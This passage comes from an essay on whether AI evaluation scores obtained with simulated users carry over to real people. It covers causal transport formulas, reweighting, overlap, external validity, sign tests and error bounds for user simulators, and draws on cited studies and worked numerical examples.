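Some diagrams need more complicated formulas, and for others no formula exists. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, gave a procedure that tells these cases apart. It splits the desired effect into smaller pieces and checks whether each piece can be estimated directly from the source experiment or, if not, from ordinary records from the target. If every piece can be estimated, the procedure combines them into a formula. They proved that any formula it returns is correct, and that the procedure is complete, meaning it returns a formula whenever the assumptions in the diagram allow one.

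When the procedure fails, no other method would succeed on the same assumptions. The proof constructs two possible worlds that match the diagram and produce identical data but have different answers to the question. The smallest example has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden cause of both, and a selection node on the outcome. Suppose the treatment is which of two AI systems a customer uses. The source experiment shows 50% success with either system, while company records show that every customer succeeds. Two explanations fit both the experiment and the records. Each customer may have picked the one system that suits them, in which case giving everyone system A would cut success to 50%. Or both systems may suit every customer, in which case success would stay at 100%.

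Completeness only covers reasoning from the diagram, so a wrong diagram still gives a wrong formula. The procedure also uses only the diagram's arrows. Pearl and Bareinboim note that stronger assumptions about the form of the relationships, such as additivity, can justify more conclusions. For example, if simulated users inflate every system's score by the same amount, the difference between two systems' scores would carry over to real people. Arrows can't represent that assumption, so a tester who relies on it has to defend it separately.

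A tester with an unreleased system also has less data than the theory allows for. The procedure can use records of the target population, but none of those records show people using the system.

### The diagram for a test with simulated users

In a test like τ-bench, the user's traits, such as patience or willingness to volunteer information, influence the user's turns. Those turns influence the outcome, which is the state of the database and what the system told the user at the end. The system and the task each directly influence both the user's turns and the outcome. The scorer assigns the outcome a score. "The user's turns" is shorthand for a series of messages, each of which can depend on everything the system has written up to that point.

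| Variable | Arrows into it from | Selection node? |
|---|---|---|
| System | None, since the tester sets it | No |
| Task | None | Only if people bring tasks that the test lacks |
| User traits | None | Yes, because the mix of users may differ |
| User turns | Traits, task, system | Yes, because users with the same traits may respond differently |
| Outcome | System, task, user turns | No, unless the system behaves differently when tested |
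| Score | Outcome | No for a database check, yes if a model gives the rating in a person's place |

The diagram depends on the test. In the medical study by Bean and colleagues, the outcome was the person's own decision about what care to seek. A diagram of that study would need an arrow directly from traits such as medical knowledge to the outcome. It would also need a selection node on the outcome, because a language model and a person may decide differently after reading the same advice.

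Zhou and colleagues changed only the user, so on this diagram any difference in success beyond chance must have come through the selection nodes on traits and turns. Their comparison can't separate the effects of the two. For example, simulated users who are too cooperative may represent too few kinds of customer, or they may play each kind badly.

### A different mix and a different mechanism

It matters which it is, because reweighting corrects only the mix. In this invented example, users are either forthcoming, giving the system what it needs without much prompting, or withholding. The system succeeds with 90% of forthcoming simulated users and 50% of withholding ones. The simulated population is 90% forthcoming and 10% withholding, so the raw score is

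$$0.9 \times 90\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 86\%.$$

A survey then finds that only 40% of the company's customers are forthcoming and 60% are withholding. The transport formula keeps the success rates from the simulation and replaces the weights:

$$0.4 \times 90\% + 0.6 \times 50\% = 66\%.$$

If the mix is the only difference, 66% is the right answer. But suppose the system succeeds with only 30% of real withholding customers. A simulated withholding user might produce the correct order number as soon as the system asks for it, whereas a person has to search through old emails, copies out the wrong number and gives up. The true success rate is then

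$$0.4 \times 90\% + 0.6 \times 30\% = 54\%.$$

The raw score was 32 points too high. Reweighting removed the 20 points that came from the mix of users but left the 12 that came from how withholding users respond. In the diagram, those 12 points come from the selection node on user turns. Its path to the score doesn't run through traits, so adjusting for traits doesn't block it.

The tester could not detect the error from the simulated results or the survey, which would be exactly the same if the true rate were 66%. Reweighting can even make the estimate worse. If real withholding customers succeeded 80% of the time, perhaps because they correct the system's mistakes while simulated ones accept them, the true rate would be 84%. The raw 86% would then be much closer than the reweighted 66%, because the raw estimate's two errors nearly cancelled and reweighting removed only one.

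A tester can omit the selection node on user turns only by assuming that the simulated user responds at every turn as a person with the same traits would. Laudy (2026), in *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, treats this turn-by-turn accuracy as a separate assumption. Researchers can check individual steps against real behaviour, but small errors may compound over a long exchange even when each step looks about right.

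### What matching personas to demographics can repair

Testers often try to make simulated users representative by giving them personas that match real customers in age, sex and country. This addresses the selection node on traits, but not the difference in how simulated and real users with the same traits respond, because the same language model writes the turns for every persona.

Reweighting may not fully correct the traits either. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, the trial recorded language skills but not age, which determined how people responded to the treatment. If New Yorkers acquire those skills at a different age, then people with equal skills in the two cities differ in age and respond differently, so reweighting by skill gives the wrong answer. A persona's age could mislead in the same way. Suppose familiarity with chatbots affects success, but a language model playing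 a 70-year-old uses a chatbot as well as one playing a 30-year-old. Matching the customers' ages would then not correct the mix of familiarity.

Research on personas gives some reason to worry about this. *PrivacySIM* (2026) tested whether language models could predict individual people's privacy choices and found that demographics alone helped little. Adding people's past experiences and privacy attitudes helped more, but even with both, the best model reached only 40.4%. According to *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026), persona attributes bring modest gains on average and help most when they explain why people's responses vary. Researchers rarely check whether attributes explain this variation before they write a persona.

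Demographic reweighting often fails to predict one group's results accurately from another's, even when both groups are real people. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, used 680 studies at 65 sites, drawn from two projects in which laboratories around the world had repeated the same psychology experiments. For each pair of sites, they predicted one site's result from the other's after adjusting for characteristics such as age, gender, education, income and political views. The real results fell outside the predicted range too often. *Beyond Reweighting* also cites a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which changes in participants' characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

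More encouragingly, Jin and colleagues found that, on a standardised scale, the unexplained difference was usually smaller than the difference in measured characteristics, so a researcher could use the measured difference to set a sensible margin of error. But they limit this to studies that try to copy one another and differ in many small, accidental ways. Replacing people with a language model is one large, deliberate change, and there is no good reason to expect the same margin to cover it.

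### Overlap

The transport formula also requires every type of user in the target to appear in the source. In symbols, $P(z)$ must be above zero wherever $P^*(z)$ is. Epidemiologists call this positivity, and it is also commonly called overlap. If no simulated user in the example withheld information, the tester would have no success rate for such users to multiply by 60%. That rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the score with people could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. More conversations with forthcoming simulated users would not narrow that range.

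Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Transportability without positivity*, used data from a trial that compared two text messages, one offering home test kits for sexually transmitted infections and one inviting people to a walk-in clinic. They removed the women from the data, which left 1,016 men, and asked what effect the messages would have at a clinic where 57% of patients were women. One option is to answer only for men, but the clinic still has to decide what to send to women. Another is to leave gender out of the adjustment, which assumes that women respond as men do. Zivich and colleagues propose using outside knowledge, such as other studies or expert judgement, to give a range of plausible values for women.

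A tester has three corresponding options. The tester could claim only that the system works for forthcoming customers, or assume that it works equally well for withholding customers, which gives an overall success rate of 90%. The third option is to use outside evidence. If that evidence shows that the system succeeds with 20% to 50% of withholding customers, the tester could report an overall rate of 48% to 66%. This range rests partly on a guess about the missing group, but Zivich and colleagues point out that the other two approaches do too, because they assume that accounting for the group would not change the result.

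Thin overlap also makes the reweighted score less precise. In a simulated test of 100 conversations with the 90/10 mix, ten withholding users carry 60% of the weight in the reweighted score. The margin of error grows from about 7 points either way for the raw score to about 19 for the reweighted one. Here the tester can shrink the margin by simulating more withholding users, as long as the language model can play them.

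That last condition is doubtful. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) cites recent studies in which simulated users behaved too much alike to match real populations. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) shows one way to look for gaps, which is to sort real and simulated conversations into clusters of similar behaviour and compare how often each cluster occurs. If a cluster contains real conversations but no simulated ones, reweighting can't correct for the missing behaviour.

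### Why user turns are not background traits

What users write depends on the system, so classifying them from old transcripts can give the wrong weights for a new one. A tester might label users as withholding if they give no order number in their first two messages, find that 60% of customers did this in last year's conversations, and use 60% as the weight. If the new system opens by asking for the order number and explaining where to find it, perhaps only 30% will fail to give it. Leaving aside any difference in mechanism, the correct estimate would then be $0.7 \times 90\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 78\%$, not the 66% obtained with the old weight.

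When the system can influence $Z$, the formula changes to

$$P^*(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(a), z)\, P^*(z \mid do(a)).$$

The weights are now the shares of users who would behave each way when talking to system $a$. In Pearl and Bareinboim's version of this case, a biological marker lies between a drug and a disease. Knowing how common the marker was before treatment isn't enough, because the drug changes it.

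$Z$ could also be the task and the whole transcript. If the scorer and the database are the same, this choice blocks the paths from traits and turns to the score, because the same words on the same task earn the same score. But the weights then describe how people's entire conversations with system $a$ would go, and the direct way to learn that is to have people use it. The tester could then score those conversations without using the formula. To measure the weights in advance, a tester has to base them on something settled before the conversation starts, such as a person's answers to a questionnaire about how they deal with customer service.

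With language models, even such traits may not stay fixed. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call this problem user drift. A persona such as "a 30-year-old man" leaves nearly everything about the man unspecified, and the model fills in the rest from context, including the system's replies. The model may start to play a serious athlete if a health coach uses technical terms, but someone less active if the coach keeps its advice general. If the second coach gets better ratings, it may be because it coaches better or because its simulated user was easier to please.

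The researchers tested this by giving simulated users an age and a sex and having them ask an assistant about a book or a film. The assistant praised the work in one condition and disparaged it in the other. Afterwards, the researchers asked the simulated users about traits such as their race, citizenship and politics. A conversation about a book or a film doesn't change a person's race, so different answers between the conditions would show that the model was simulating different people. The answers differed for most models.

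The size of the difference is hard to judge. Their measure takes the gap between the two conditions in the share of simulated users giving each answer, adds up these gaps, and halves the total. With 30 conversations per condition, as in most of their experiments, an evenly split yes-or-no question would show a gap of about 0.10 by chance. When they wrote more of the simulated users' own answers into the personas, the measured effect of the assistant's praise changed at first and then levelled off. This is better evidence of a difference, because the effect should have stayed about the same throughout if both conditions had involved the same kinds of people.

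The choice of added details also mattered. In a companion experiment with opinion surveys, adding region, income, education and marital status initially increased drift in several models, while adding answers to questions closely related to the topic reduced it. Gui and Toubia (2023) point out in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that putting a characteristic in a prompt does more than select users who have it. For example, mentioning a low income may lead the model to make money a theme of the conversation.

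Drift is hard to represent in a selection diagram because it adds an arrow from the system to the user's traits that exists only in the simulation, while the standard definition has both settings share the same arrows. A tester can still represent it by counting only the persona's text as the trait and treating drift as part of how the simulated user produces its turns. Drift is then one more difference in mechanism, which reweighting can't correct.

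### The objection that nobody can draw the true diagram

The method depends on knowing where to put the selection nodes, and critics can fairly say that nobody does. Human conversation has more causes than anyone could list, and few people would claim to know how a language model plays an annoyed customer. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that their method requires more background knowledge than an ordinary causal graph does, and that this knowledge may be only partly available.

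They reply that a diagram states assumptions explicitly, so others can dispute them. A tester who reports 86% as the expected success rate with people has made assumptions too. Unless errors happen to cancel, that figure is right only if no selection node has an open path to the score, which means the same mix of users, the same responses and the same scoring. This is a much stronger claim than the one behind the reweighted 66%, and the tester hasn't written it down. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes the same habit in behavioural research, where scientists show that a model matches people in one setting and then use it in place of people in a related one, without adjustment. Deaton and Cartwright argue in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* that even a trial with real people gives an estimate for the people in that trial, and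 that extending it to anyone else requires justification.

The reply gives a good reason to draw the diagram, but it doesn't make the transport formula usable. Given the behavioural differences that researchers have measured, an accurate diagram for today's simulated users needs a selection node on user turns, and with that node no reweighting by traits can justify a level claim. The diagram does show which human data would help. In the worked example, the missing number is the success rate with real people who withhold information. A tester who trusts the 90% figure for forthcoming users, and can run only a few dozen conversations with real people, should run them with customers who withhold information.

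## Which people, tasks, outcomes and settings does the claim cover?

Before recruiting those customers, the tester has to decide who counts as a customer, what they want and what counts as success. A result may carry over to one group of people and not to another, so a claim about "real people" is too vague to check. External validity is whether a finding holds beyond the study that produced it. The political scientists Naoki Egami and Erin Hartman split it into four dimensions: units, treatments, outcomes and contexts. They ask researchers to name a target for each. They found a formal analysis of external validity in the main text of only 11% of the experimental studies that the *American Political Science Review* published from 2015 to 2019.

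### The four dimensions in a test with simulated users

Units are normally the people in a study, but in a conversation test it makes sense to treat a person and the task they bring as one unit. Frattini and colleagues note that software engineering researchers have long argued over whether students can stand in for professional developers, and a language model is a more unusual substitute than a student. A claim fails on this dimension when a tester applies it to people the simulated user represents badly, such as speakers of African American Vernacular English when GPT-4o played the user. A claim can also fail when real tasks differ from the simulated ones. τ-bench gives its simulated customers clear instructions about what they want, but many real customers haven't decided.

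The treatment is whatever the researchers compare, such as two versions of a system. A simulated user may not receive the same treatment as a person. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) simulates A/B tests, in which a company shows randomly chosen customers one of two versions of a page or message. In the paper's illustration, the model reads that the current banner offers free shipping and the new one says "Members save 20% today", and is asked whether a given customer would click. A real shopper isn't asked that question and may never notice the banner.

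Results can mislead when the test measures something other than the outcome the tester cares about. In the larger τ-bench study, people judged most of the conversations that failed the database check to be successful. The test also ends when the simulated customer stops talking, so it can't show whether a customer would call again next week about the same parcel, which a shop also cares about.

The context is the time, place and circumstances of the study. In *SimGym*, Li, Malik and colleagues (2026) simulated shoppers' reactions to redesigned online shops on Shopify. They left out shops where promotions, price changes or new stock would have masked the effect of the redesign. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect, but their results don't cover a redesign launched during a sale.

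Egami and Hartman treat a characteristic as a feature of the units (here, the participants) if it varies within the study, and as a feature of the context if it doesn't. No participant in the τ-bench study stood to lose their own money, so having something at stake is a feature of the context. A tester therefore can't compare participants who had money at stake with those who didn't and reweight the results.

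### Simulated users, paid participants and customers

Studies that compare simulated users with "humans" often use people paid to follow a script. These people differ from customers in several ways, which readers can miss when a study calls them "humans".

| | Simulated user | Paid participant | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for taking part | An instruction | Payment | A problem of their own |
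| Knowledge of the problem | The script | The script | Memory, old emails, earlier calls |
| Cost if the system fails | None | Little or none | Lost money, time or health |
| Experience with the system | None | Usually one to four tasks | Possibly years |

Suppose a system succeeds in 70% of conversations with simulated users and 68% of those with paid participants. The two-point difference is reassuring about participants, but the success rate among customers is still unknown. If that rate is 15 points above or below the participants' rate, the simulated score is off by 13 or 17 points, respectively.

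Some of the agreement between simulated users and human participants also comes from the script. In the τ-bench task about Mia Li, both receive the same instruction to cancel and rebook if the airline refuses a change. A real traveller may have to work out that fallback during the conversation.

Motivation could raise or lower the success rate. A customer who is owed $400 may try five times, while one who is owed $4 may not finish the first attempt. Giving up is especially hard to study with a script, because participants expect payment for completing the task. Zhou and colleagues' quality check would probably also have removed anyone who quit in irritation.

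Private knowledge matters most in the medical study by Bean and colleagues, whose participants read descriptions of symptoms written by someone else. A person with a real headache has to notice that their neck is stiff and decide it's worth mentioning. But they can also answer questions that the written scenario doesn't cover, so participants given a scenario could do better or worse than real patients.

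Repeated use can change how people behave. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* retells a case from the philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*. An irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one, and at first most villagers were better off. But landowners had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring labourers, and the poorest villagers lost wages. A forecast based on the village before the project would have missed this. Customers may likewise learn which phrases get a refund, or learn to ask for a person straight away, and a study that tests each participant only once can't detect either change.

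Researchers found that spoken-dialogue systems that did well in laboratory tests did not always do well after release, partly because real callers behaved differently and partly because they called under different conditions. *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) compared calls to a public bus-information line from recruited people in a laboratory with calls from members of the public.

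*PsyBer-Agent* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 real visitors to a website with 500 simulated users. The visitors agreed to browse pages of recommendations and click or skip, and the simulated users did the same with the same recommender. The click rate was 30.0% for visitors and 29.6% for simulated users. The simulated users' rate fell to 27.8% without memory, and to 25.0% without memory or user profiles.

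That is a close match on an average, but in a separate test on film-viewing records, the same simulator chose the right action in only 27.5% of decisions. It still did better than the four rival simulators. The visitors also knew that they were in an experiment and had little to lose. Zhang and colleagues say their result does not establish that the simulator can predict satisfaction, or how different recommenders would rank in a live test.

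### Carrying over the size of an effect, or only its sign

Egami and Hartman distinguish between carrying over the size of an effect and carrying over its sign, meaning whether it is positive or negative. When two AI systems are compared, the size corresponds to the difference claim (how much better one system is) and the sign to the ranking claim (which system is better). Carrying over the sign requires weaker assumptions, so it may be possible even when carrying over the size is not.

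In their test for the sign of an effect, researchers measure the effect in $K$ settings, chosen to vary enough that the effect in the target lies between the smallest and largest of the $K$ effects. This condition is called the range assumption. If it holds and all $K$ effects are positive, the effect in the target must be positive too.

Suppose a tester compares a new system, B, with an old one, A, using four kinds of simulated customer. For each kind, the tester calculates a one-sided p-value, the probability of seeing a lead at least as large as B's if B were no better than A.

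| Simulated customers | p-value |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.004 |
| Withholding information | 0.01 |
| Changing their minds | 0.02 |
| Leaving after five turns | 0.20 |

To test whether B is better in at least $r$ of the $K$ settings, the tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and computes

$$\tilde p_{(r)} = \max\bigl\{(K-r+1)\,p_{(r)},\ \tilde p_{(r-1)}\bigr\}, \qquad \tilde p_{(0)} = 0.$$

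The multiplier corrects for having several chances to find a small p-value by luck. The adjusted p-values are 0.016 for at least one setting, 0.03 for at least two, 0.04 for at least three and 0.20 for all four. At the usual 5% threshold, the tester can conclude that B is better in at least three settings, but can't conclude that it is better in all four. The range assumption guarantees that B is also better in the target only if B is better in all four.

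Egami and Hartman applied the test to survey experiments in the United States and Denmark on how people explain economic news. The theory predicted that the governing party's supporters would credit it for good news and its opponents would not. At the 5% threshold, 11 of 12 estimates passed among opponents and 8 of 12 among supporters, so the theory holds up better for opponents.

When all the settings are simulated, the range assumption is the one most likely to fail. If the tester had left out the customers who leave early, B would have passed in all three remaining settings ($p = 0.02$), and the tester would have concluded that B was better with people. But B might lead only because it asks more questions before acting, which does no harm with a simulated user who never leaves. Adding other patient personas would not help, since B could lead with all of them and still trail with real customers.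 Egami and Hartman advise choosing some settings where the researcher expects a smaller effect than in the target, so the tester should include customers who are likely to dislike B.

The settings should otherwise be as alike as possible. *Sign-Congruence, External Validity and Replication* warns that even minor differences in design between a study and its replication can introduce a discrepancy, and that the problem grows with the number of studies. If a tester changes both the scorer and the type of customer and the result reverses, they won't know which change caused it.

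### Simulated A/B tests against real ones

Past A/B tests offer a direct check on simulated results because they record what customers did on their own. Łajewska (2026) explains in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* that simulation appeals to companies because they could screen designs without waiting weeks for enough traffic.

Hut and Masoero, who work at Amazon, re-ran 67 marketing tests with 1,000 simulated customers per test, each modelled on a real customer from the original test. The size of the effect did not carry over, because the simulated customers reacted much more strongly to a change of banner than the real customers had. The average error was several times as large as the typical real effect.

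The simulated and real effects had the same sign in 70% of tests, a result that is harder to judge. Always guessing "positive" would have scored 57%. The real effects were so small that two runs of the same real test would agree on the sign only 69% of the time. That means even a forecaster who knew the true direction of every effect would match the recorded results in at most about 81% of tests. A score of 70% would therefore be respectable if it came from knowledge of the individual tests, but the simulated customers and the historical results both leaned towards positive effects, which raises agreement without that knowledge. Hut and Masoero conclude that the 70% is not clear evidence that the simulation can predict direction.

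The Shopify results are more encouraging. Li and colleagues simulated 600 shoppers in each of 50 shops and compared the change in their add-to-cart rate with the change among real shoppers. The direction matched in 77% of shops (95% confidence interval 66% to 87%). The correlation between simulated and real changes was 0.55, which a general lean towards positive effects can't produce. Without profiles built from each shop's own traffic, agreement on direction fell to 44% and the correlation to 0.02.

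The correlation of 0.55 doesn't show whether the simulation got the size of the changes right, because it would be the same if the simulation had exaggerated every change tenfold. The figures also cover only the largest group of engaged visitors, who accounted for 64.5% of sessions. Nobody in either study talked to an AI system, so the results are at best indirect evidence about simulated users in conversation.

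### The extrapolator's circle

In each of these comparisons, the researchers already had the human results. A tester with a new system doesn't, which leads to a problem that Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Critics of animal experiments have used it to argue that studies on rats can't tell us about humans. Applied to simulated users, the argument goes as follows:

1. A tester uses simulated users because results with people are unavailable or too expensive.
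2. A simulated result supports a claim about people only if simulated users resemble people in the respects that affect the result.
3. To know that they do, the tester must know what produces the result with people.
4. A tester who knows that can work out the result with people directly and doesn't need the simulation.

On this argument, the simulation is either unjustified or unnecessary. One response, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that simulated users resemble people unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that, oddly, this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows. Simulated users are already known to behave differently from people, so simple induction can't be used for them.

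Steel rejects premise 3. He argues that researchers can compare only the stages where an important difference is likely, without knowing the whole causal process in the target. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison from mould that causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Testing it on people would be unethical, so researchers compared how rats, mice and humans break it down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice neutralised the poison very effectively but rats and humans did not, so the rat was the better guide to humans. Steel adds that a late stage is especially informative if every effect has to pass through it, because a match there means any earlier differences didn't matter.

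In the selection diagram for τ-bench, all the differences between simulated users and people affect the score through the user's turns. A tester could therefore compare those turns without measuring people's success rate. But what people write depends on the system, and nobody has used the new system yet, so there are no human turns with it to compare.

Khosrowi makes this objection in general form in *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019). People had already eaten aflatoxin and some had developed cancer, so researchers were explaining something that had happened. Forecasting the effect of something new is harder. Khosrowi's example is a plan to hand out free mosquito nets against malaria. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people fish with them instead. Before anyone has a net, no local records can show which will happen, and handing out nets to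 find out would make the extrapolation pointless.

Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately, for example by exposing local mosquitoes to the insecticide and asking people what they would do with a net. Someone testing a chatbot could likewise check whether customers can find their order numbers, or ask them when they would give up on the chatbot. Khosrowi accepts that people may misjudge or misreport their future behaviour, and that their answers alone won't show how large an effect is.

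Data from before a test can also help. Hut and Masoero simulated customers in the period before each of 16 tests, compared them with the real customers, and fitted a correction for the simulated customers' excess activity. The correction cut the squared error of the predicted effects about 77-fold without using any data on the new banners. But this method assumes that a correction learned from ordinary activity also fits reactions to a new banner. Most of the real effects were tiny, so predicting no effect would probably also have cut the error a great deal.

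Steel's reply therefore helps testers decide where to look, but it can't establish how people will respond to a system they have never used. The circle is less of an obstacle here than in toxicology because premise 1 is usually only half true. Testing a customer-service agent on people is expensive, but a company can afford a few dozen conversations even if it can't afford ten thousand. When a test could hurt someone, such as a user in distress, the tester may have to rely on partial evidence alone. Otherwise, the tester can check the simulated user against people on one system and then use it to test later versions, provided that the match doesn't depend on that particular system.

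## Does a simulated user built from conversations with one system hold for a new system?

A simulated user that matches real people on one system will match them on a new one only if it also responds as they would to things the first system never did. Suppose a shop's old chatbot always asked customers to type in an order number, and the new one asks them to pick from a list of recent orders. The shop may have thousands of old transcripts for fine-tuning a simulated user, but none contains a reply to such a list. The simulated user's replies to the list will be guesses, and the new chatbot's score will depend on them.

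Testing with role-played simulated users requires the same assumption. A tester who adjusts the prompt until conversations with the current system look right has checked the simulated user only against that system's behaviour. A system can also depend on the simulated user it was trained with. Suh and colleagues found that an assistant trained against a role-played simulated user does comparatively poorly with a fine-tuned one.

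### The user as a rule for the next turn

Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable User Simulation*, describe a conversation as a process in which two rules take turns. Let $h_{t-1}$ be the task and everything said before the user's turn $t$. The user's rule, $p_H(u_t \mid h_{t-1})$, gives the probability that a person writes message $u_t$ at that point. The system's rule, $\pi_a(r_t \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)$, gives the probability that system $a$ answers with reply $r_t$. The probability of a whole conversation $\tau$ is then

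$$P_H^a(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_H(u_t \mid h_{t-1})\; \pi_a(r_t \mid h_{t-1}, u_t).$$

Only the factor $\pi_a$ depends on the system. Within a conversation, people react to what they have read, not to the software behind it, so a tester who knew $p_H$ for every possible history could substitute any new system and get the right answer. But the tester has only $p_S$, the simulated user's rule, which was learned from the histories the old system happened to produce.

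### How small errors add up

Suppose that after every possible history, the distribution of the simulated user's next message differs from a person's by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.05, then the probability that the next message gives the order number, contains a swear word, or fits any other description differs by at most 5 percentage points between the simulated user and the person.

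Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show how such errors build up by tracking the overlap, which is one minus the total variation. To calculate it, take the smaller of the two probabilities for each possible message and add them all up. Before the first turn the overlap is 1. Each user turn keeps at least $1-\varepsilon$ of whatever overlap was there before. The system's replies keep all of it, because the same system answers the same text in the same way. After $T$ turns, at least $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ is left. A pass is an event too, so the success rates can differ by at most the remainder:

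$$|V_S(a) - V_H(a)| \le 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and ten turns, the limit is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. If the simulated success rate is 70%, the success rate with people could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

The gap between simulated and human success rates can be large. Suppose a task succeeds if the user stays for ten turns and fails otherwise. If the simulated user always stays and real people have a 5% chance of giving up at each turn, the system succeeds in 100% of simulated conversations and about 60% of human ones.

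The argument comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns what to do from rewards, often by practising in an imperfect model of its surroundings. Kearns and Singh proved the original simulation lemma in 2002. It gives an upper limit on the gap between a fixed strategy's value in the model and its value in reality. In a conversation test, the system is the strategy and the simulated user is part of the model. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the limit grows with the square of the horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter, because an early error affects the reward at every later step.

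When a test gives only one score, at the end, the error bound doesn't grow with the square of the number of turns. The older style of proof then gives a bound of $T\varepsilon$, which is 0.50 after ten turns and 1.00 after 20, where it no longer rules anything out. Lobel and Parr point out that this approach counts more misplaced probability than there is in total. Their bound is 0.64 after 20 turns.

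Even so, the bound is usually too loose to guarantee an accurate score. To guarantee a score within 5 points over ten turns, a tester would need an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.005. In the larger τ-bench study, the gap in politeness alone between GPT-4o and people suggests an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.34, which puts the ten-turn bound at 98 points. Yet the general language models in that study overrated the system by at most 14 points.

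Actual errors can be much smaller than the worst case, which requires every difference to change the result, and always in the same direction. Total variation counts every difference, whether or not it affects the score. A customer who writes "please" can get the same refund as one who doesn't. If a simulated customer gives the order number at once and a person gives it two turns later, when asked, both conversations may end with the database in the same state.

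The bound can also be too optimistic if the tester measures $\varepsilon$ on old transcripts, because $\varepsilon$ has to hold after every history that the new system can produce. A second version of the lemma in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* starts from the average error on the old data, but adds a term for how far the new strategy departs from the one used to collect that data. Laudy adds a similar "extrapolation penalty", which old transcripts don't show, to a simulator's measured error. He expects the penalty to be small when the old and new conditions are of the same kind, and large when the new condition is unlike anything the simulator has been exposed to.

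### Labels taken from finished conversations

Testers often want to simulate a particular kind of user, such as an impatient one, and a common way of doing this makes the simulated user more dependent on the old system. A language model labels the user in each finished transcript. Testers then fine-tune the simulated user to predict each of the user's messages from the label and the conversation so far. To test a new system, they supply a label and run the conversation.

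Suppose the old chatbot kept misreading requests, and customers lost their tempers. The language model labels these customers "easily frustrated", which treats their dissatisfaction with the old chatbot as a personality trait. A simulated user given that label may get angry at a new chatbot even if it makes no mistakes.

Tennenholtz and colleagues call this look-ahead bias, because the label contains information about turns that haven't happened yet. Their first theorem gives its size. For any conversation $\tau$,

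$$\frac{P_S^a(\tau)}{P_H^a(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P_{\text{old}}(z \mid h_{t-1}, u_t)}{P_{\text{old}}(z \mid h_{t-1}, u_t, r_t)}\right],$$

where $z$ is the label that the conversation would receive. Each fraction compares the probability of that label just before and just after the system's reply, with the old system in charge. If no reply ever changes the odds of a label, every fraction is 1 and the bias disappears. Otherwise the simulated conversations generally have the wrong probabilities, even if the language model has learned the labelled transcripts perfectly.

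Their example is a recommender that can offer one of two items. People buy the better item 80% of the time and the worse one 20% of the time. The old recommender offered each equally often, so half of its transcripts get the label "made a purchase". A simulated user with that label buys whatever is offered, and one without it never buys. A new recommender that always offers the better item would therefore score 50% in simulation and 80% with people. By the same reasoning, one that always offers the worse item would score 50% in simulation and 20% with people, so the best and worst possible recommenders would get the same simulated score.

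A tester might try to correct the error by weighting each simulated conversation according to how likely it would be if labelled people talked with the new system. Each weight is a product of one ratio per turn. By the second theorem, if every ratio has a variance of at least $\eta$, the variance of the product over $T$ turns is at least $(1+\eta)^T - 1$. In a small worked example, Tennenholtz and colleagues get $\eta = 0.125$ at the first step. If that held at every turn, 1,000 weighted conversations would carry about as much information as 310 unweighted ones after ten turns, and fewer than 100 after 20.

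They call this "controllability collapse" and describe it as an explosion in the variance of test results. This applies only to the weighted results. The variance of a plain success rate is bounded because each conversation scores 0 or 1, so a tester who ignores the weights gets a stable but wrong answer. The theorem also assumes that every turn adds at least $\eta$, which a change of system makes likely but doesn't guarantee.

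### Repairs, and how well they worked

Given the first theorem, the most direct fix is to use only traits fixed before the conversation starts, such as the user's goal or expertise. But these traits are hard to determine. Tennenholtz and colleagues had a language model infer traits such as expertise from complete transcripts, so the old system's behaviour may have influenced these labels too.

They also propose letting the user's state change during the conversation. A language model labels the user's mood, mental load and intention at each turn, using only the preceding conversation. The simulated user learns to predict this state and then write a message that fits it. The tester can choose a starting mood and a rule for how it changes, such as patience that runs out quickly after misunderstandings, but can no longer specify in advance that the user will end up frustrated.

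One study tested this with conversations in which people shopped for shoes using 13 versions of an assistant. It trained simulated users on conversations with nine versions and tested them on the other four. The table shows how often frustration appeared.

| Assistant | People | Label "ends frustrated" | Rule: average patience | Rule: low patience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wordy expert | 13.4% | 77.4% | 14.8% | 38.6% |
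| Very terse | 11.9% | 75.6% | 16.6% | 32.4% |
| Enthusiastic rambler | 8.9% | 75.2% | 11.0% | 14.6% |
| Sympathetic listener | 8.1% | 78.0% | 9.8% | 9.8% |

With the label, simulated users got frustrated at nearly the same rate whichever assistant they talked to, which defeats the purpose of the test. With the low-patience rule, the rate differed greatly between assistants. Nobody measured how often real impatient people get frustrated with these assistants, so the pattern in the last column is plausible but unconfirmed.

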